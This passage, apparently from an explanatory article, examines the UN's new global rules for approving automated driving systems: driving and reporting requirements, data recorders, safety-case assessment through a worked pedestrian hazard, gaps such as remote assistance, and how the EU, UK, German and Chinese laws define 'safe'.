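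The rules describe how an ADS must drive in normal, critical and failure situations, mostly without giving numbers. In normal traffic it must obey the law, respond to anything relevant to driving, and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. It must also have a way to respond to police officers and others directing traffic. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives examples such as an officer using lights, a siren or a sign to tell vehicles not to overtake. The Waymo car that tried to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 failed to follow roughly this kind of instruction.

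In a critical situation, the ADS must not cause a collision, and if it cannot avoid one, it must try to reduce its severity. Uber's software in Tempe would have conflicted with the second requirement, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it would prevent a collision altogether.

After a failure, the ADS may have to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for roughly what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the expected result as a fully stopped car with its parking brake on and perhaps its hazard lights flashing.

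### Reports after approval

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate problems and report certain occurrences to the authorities. These include collisions above a threshold, failures to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary, and failures to meet the driving requirements. Because those requirements include obeying traffic law, a manufacturer would probably have to report a car that passed a loading school bus, even if it hit nobody. The American crash reporting order does not require manufacturers to report traffic violations that don't involve a crash.

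How much the authorities learn will depend on how they interpret the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International argued in April 2026 that a manufacturer need not report a car that reaches a mitigated risk condition but stops in an unsafe place. On that reading, a robotaxi that broke down and stopped on a railway crossing would not count as a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. The manufacturer might have to report the event under another heading, but the statistics could easily omit the most dangerous part, which is that the car stopped on the crossing.

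Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder that authorities can read through a standard interface. A May 2026 amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, set the recording period for images to run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the Cruise car in San Francisco had recorded images for that period around its impact with the woman, they would have covered about five seconds of the dragging. They would have started less than a second after she stepped onto the crosswalk. Officials would have depended less on which video the company played and what its staff chose to mention, although the manufacturer still supplies the information needed to interpret the data.

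### One hazard: a pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a robotaxi on residential streets with a 30 mph limit, day and night, in dry weather and rain. One hazard is that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The manufacturer claims its car will avoid the collision whenever a competent and careful driver would. The questions in this table follow the rules and the draft guidance, but the answers are invented.

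| Subject | What an assessor could ask | An inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Who decided how fast the car may pass a parked van, and on what grounds? | The team agreed on a speed, but nobody recorded why |
| ODD | Does it include vehicles tall enough to hide an adult? | It lists "street parking" and nothing more |
| Human comparison | How fast would a careful driver approach this van? | The model driver starts at whatever speed the ADS chose |
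| Coverage | Which combinations of street, light, weather and pedestrian did the company test? | 10,000 runs, all with an adult walking at a steady pace |
| Simulation | Did the simulator correctly predict the results on the test track? | Yes, on a dry track |
| Test collisions | Why did the car hit a dummy in March, and what has changed since? | The dummy appeared too late to avoid |
| Monitoring | What will the company count once the cars are in service? | Collisions with pedestrians |

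The question about test collisions comes from wording that SAE International proposed for the guidance. If an ADS collides with something during testing, the manufacturer must look for the root cause. For example, it might be true that a test dummy appeared too late, but that does not explain why the car was going too fast to stop. If the ADS contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show how it fixed the cause in the final version.

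A single question from the assessor can change the design. In the earlier example of a residential street, a car at 20 mph stopped in about 10 metres on a dry road, short of a pedestrian who stepped out 12 metres ahead. Suppose the assessor notices that the manufacturer tested only on dry roads. If the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared in the wet, instead of 7, it needs about 12.5 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at roughly 5 mph. Slowing to 19 mph in rain would cut the stopping distance to about 11.5 metres. The assessor should insist on the lower speed because it delays passengers so little, even if the manufacturer argues that a careful driver would have hit the pedestrian too.

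The assessor can also choose some tests, called confirmatory tests in the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these may take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and some may use simulation. For this hazard, the assessor might choose a child on a scooter at dusk, in light rain. Ten successful runs would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails in fewer than about 26% of such events. The tests are mainly useful for checking the manufacturer's evidence. If the simulator predicted that the car would stop two metres short, but the car hits the dummy, thousands of other simulated results become doubtful.

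These tests could still miss the most useful precaution, slowing down before anybody appears. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised this problem in its comments on the EU's draft rules for automated vehicles. It welcomed the requirement for cars to anticipate danger, but objected that the assessment did not explicitly cover it. The same issue arose in the Waymo collision in Santa Monica.

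### Why the rules rely on argument

Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Fixed tests work well for brakes because every car has to stop and stopping distance is easy to measure. Driving is much harder to reduce to a list of tests. A robotaxi in a flat, dry suburb faces different hazards from a driverless truck on mountain roads, and a list that tried to cover both would be enormous and still incomplete.

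Manufacturers can also prepare for a test they know in advance. A car could learn to stop for the test dummy behind the test van and still be bad at detecting children on scooters. If a safety case works as intended, the manufacturer has to find the hazards of its own service, including those not on the regulator's list. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, supported the GTR's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements.

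Tests with a clear result are still useful. An authority could check in an afternoon whether a car stops for a loading school bus, and the rules would allow this as a confirmatory test. But each authority decides whether to run such tests, so one country might run an important basic test that another skips.

### Can the assessor judge the argument?

The main objection to this approach is that an assessor may be unable to tell a good safety case from a bad one. The manufacturer has hundreds of engineers, years of data and a strong interest in approval, while the authority may have only a handful of specialists and a few months. An assessor may therefore check only that the document has something under every heading. The manufacturer then gets a certificate that implies a more thorough assessment than the car received.

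Mutual recognition makes the problem worse. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for competent staff also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval, and the United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority granting it. This is reasonable, since repeating every review would defeat the purpose of recognition. But manufacturers may apply wherever they expect the easiest review, and one weak authority could then let a vehicle into many countries.

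A defender of the safety case can reply that fixed tests need expertise too, because someone has to choose the tests years before anyone builds the car. The granting authority can also demand more evidence or watch the car drive, and later monitoring should show whether the manufacturer's claims were true.

The reply is fairly strong for hazards that people can easily imagine. Before Waymo entered San Antonio, an assessor could have asked what its cars do on a 40 mph road when they reach water they may not be able to cross. An accurate answer would have been that they may slow down but not stop. An assessor could also have asked Cruise what its cars do after hitting a pedestrian. Neither question requires knowledge of neural networks, and the answers would have worried most people.

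It is much weaker for faults hidden in the software, such as Uber's discarded tracking history or the school bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 release. Waymo's own engineers missed the school bus fault before release, so an outside assessor would probably have missed it too. For faults like these, an assessor can at most check that the company has good ways of finding them and enough other protection if it misses one.

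### What the first version leaves out

The rules do not yet cover remote assistance, which the expert group put on a list of missing subjects in the spring of 2026. This is a serious omission, because in January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin drove past a loading school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it that it could proceed. An assessor could still ask about remote assistants as part of the safety case, but the rules give little guidance on what a good answer would be.

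A separate list of questions about putting the rules into practice includes system updates and thresholds. Authorities will have to decide which updates need a new review, as they would under London and Danks's staged approval.

The expert group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with first drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The agenda for its next meeting, in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026, includes the safety case, comparisons with human drivers, and systems that use AI all the way from sensors to driving commands (GlobalAutoRegs). The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

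### What the laws mean by "safe"

An assessor can decide whether a car is safe enough only if the law makes clear what "safe enough" means. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) compared earlier UN, EU, British and German documents and found that they differ considerably. The main distinction is between absolute safety, meaning no risk at all, and relative safety, meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable.

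| Document | When a vehicle is safe enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 (Level 3) and the EU's 2022 rules | When it adds no risk compared with a vehicle that a person drives competently and carefully | Neither document defines "safety" or "risk" |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | When it meets an "acceptably safe standard", at least equal to careful and competent human drivers | It does not define "risk" and leaves the details to later rules |
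| German ordinance on autonomous driving (2022) | In some passages, when it endangers nobody; in others, when it is as safe as human drivers, or safer | It contradicts itself |

Germany's ordinance sets three conflicting safety standards. The first requires the authority to revoke a permit if danger to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Taken literally, this would ban every automated car, because nobody can rule out all danger from a moving vehicle. The second accepts the ordinary level of risk in local traffic, and the third requires tests showing that the car is safer than a human-driven one. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would meet only the second standard.

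The ordinance also mixes up two engineering standards. A company that wants its cars to accept a gap of less than three seconds before a collision at an intersection must justify this with a safety evaluation, which can follow ISO 26262. But that standard covers malfunctions, and a car that chooses too small a gap may be working as its designers intended, which ISO 21448 covers. A company could therefore comply with the ordinance without analysing the danger of choosing too small a gap.

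The documents also differ in which harms they cover. The EU rules are mainly concerned with human life and health. Nolte and colleagues read the British Act as also covering broken traffic laws and inconvenience to the public, so that a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour causes some harm even if it endangers nobody. Nolte and colleagues preferred the British approach because it lets developers weigh safety against mobility openly, though they thought it too early to judge a law that still lacked detailed rules.

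Their analysis appeared 16 months before the UN vote. The new rules still define safety in relative terms, requiring an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to let each manufacturer explain how it applies this standard, without presuming that any method is better than another. A manufacturer could use Waymo's model of an always-attentive driver, or it could set out how a careful person behaves, including how slowly they pass a parked van. The two methods could lead to different verdicts on the same car, so the assessor has to judge the method of comparison as well as the result.

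The definition of a road user is unsettled. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. The UN's experts noted that the draft already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The experts agreed to consider the proposal further, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

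### The EU, the UK and China in late 2026

The EU already has rules for approving fully automated vehicles, so it does not have to wait for Regulation No. 185. The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers normal and critical traffic, the boundaries of the ODD, failures and cybersecurity, and explains how to derive test scenarios from a vehicle's ODD. A 2026 amendment added separate requirements for automated valet parking. ETSC had argued that an audit was not enough to show that a car would obey another country's traffic laws, and that the car should also be tested on that country's roads. The EU generally makes UN vehicle regulations mandatory for its members but can amend them, so it will have to fit Regulation No. 185 together with its own rules.

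The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The law commissions had also considered using the standard of a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or that of the average human driver. Some people who responded to their consultation thought all three standards were too low, according to the report on the Scottish Law Commission's website. A car 10% safer than the average driver, the lower threshold in RAND's model, could still fail the British test. The Act was not yet fully implemented in July 2026. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, wrote that the government still had to develop secondary legislation and procedures for approving vehicles, licensing operators and monitoring cars in use. He expected the UK to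 follow the UN's technical requirements within its own system.

China voted for the GTR and is preparing a national regulation. Its representative told the UN's experts in January 2026 that this regulation would build on the GTR and add more detailed provisions to suit the Chinese regulatory system, according to GlobalAutoRegs. After the vote in June, China said it was willing to implement the global rules. More detailed requirements could give Chinese assessors something more specific to check than a manufacturer's argument. However, a company with a safety case accepted in Europe might then need further evidence before its cars could drive in China.
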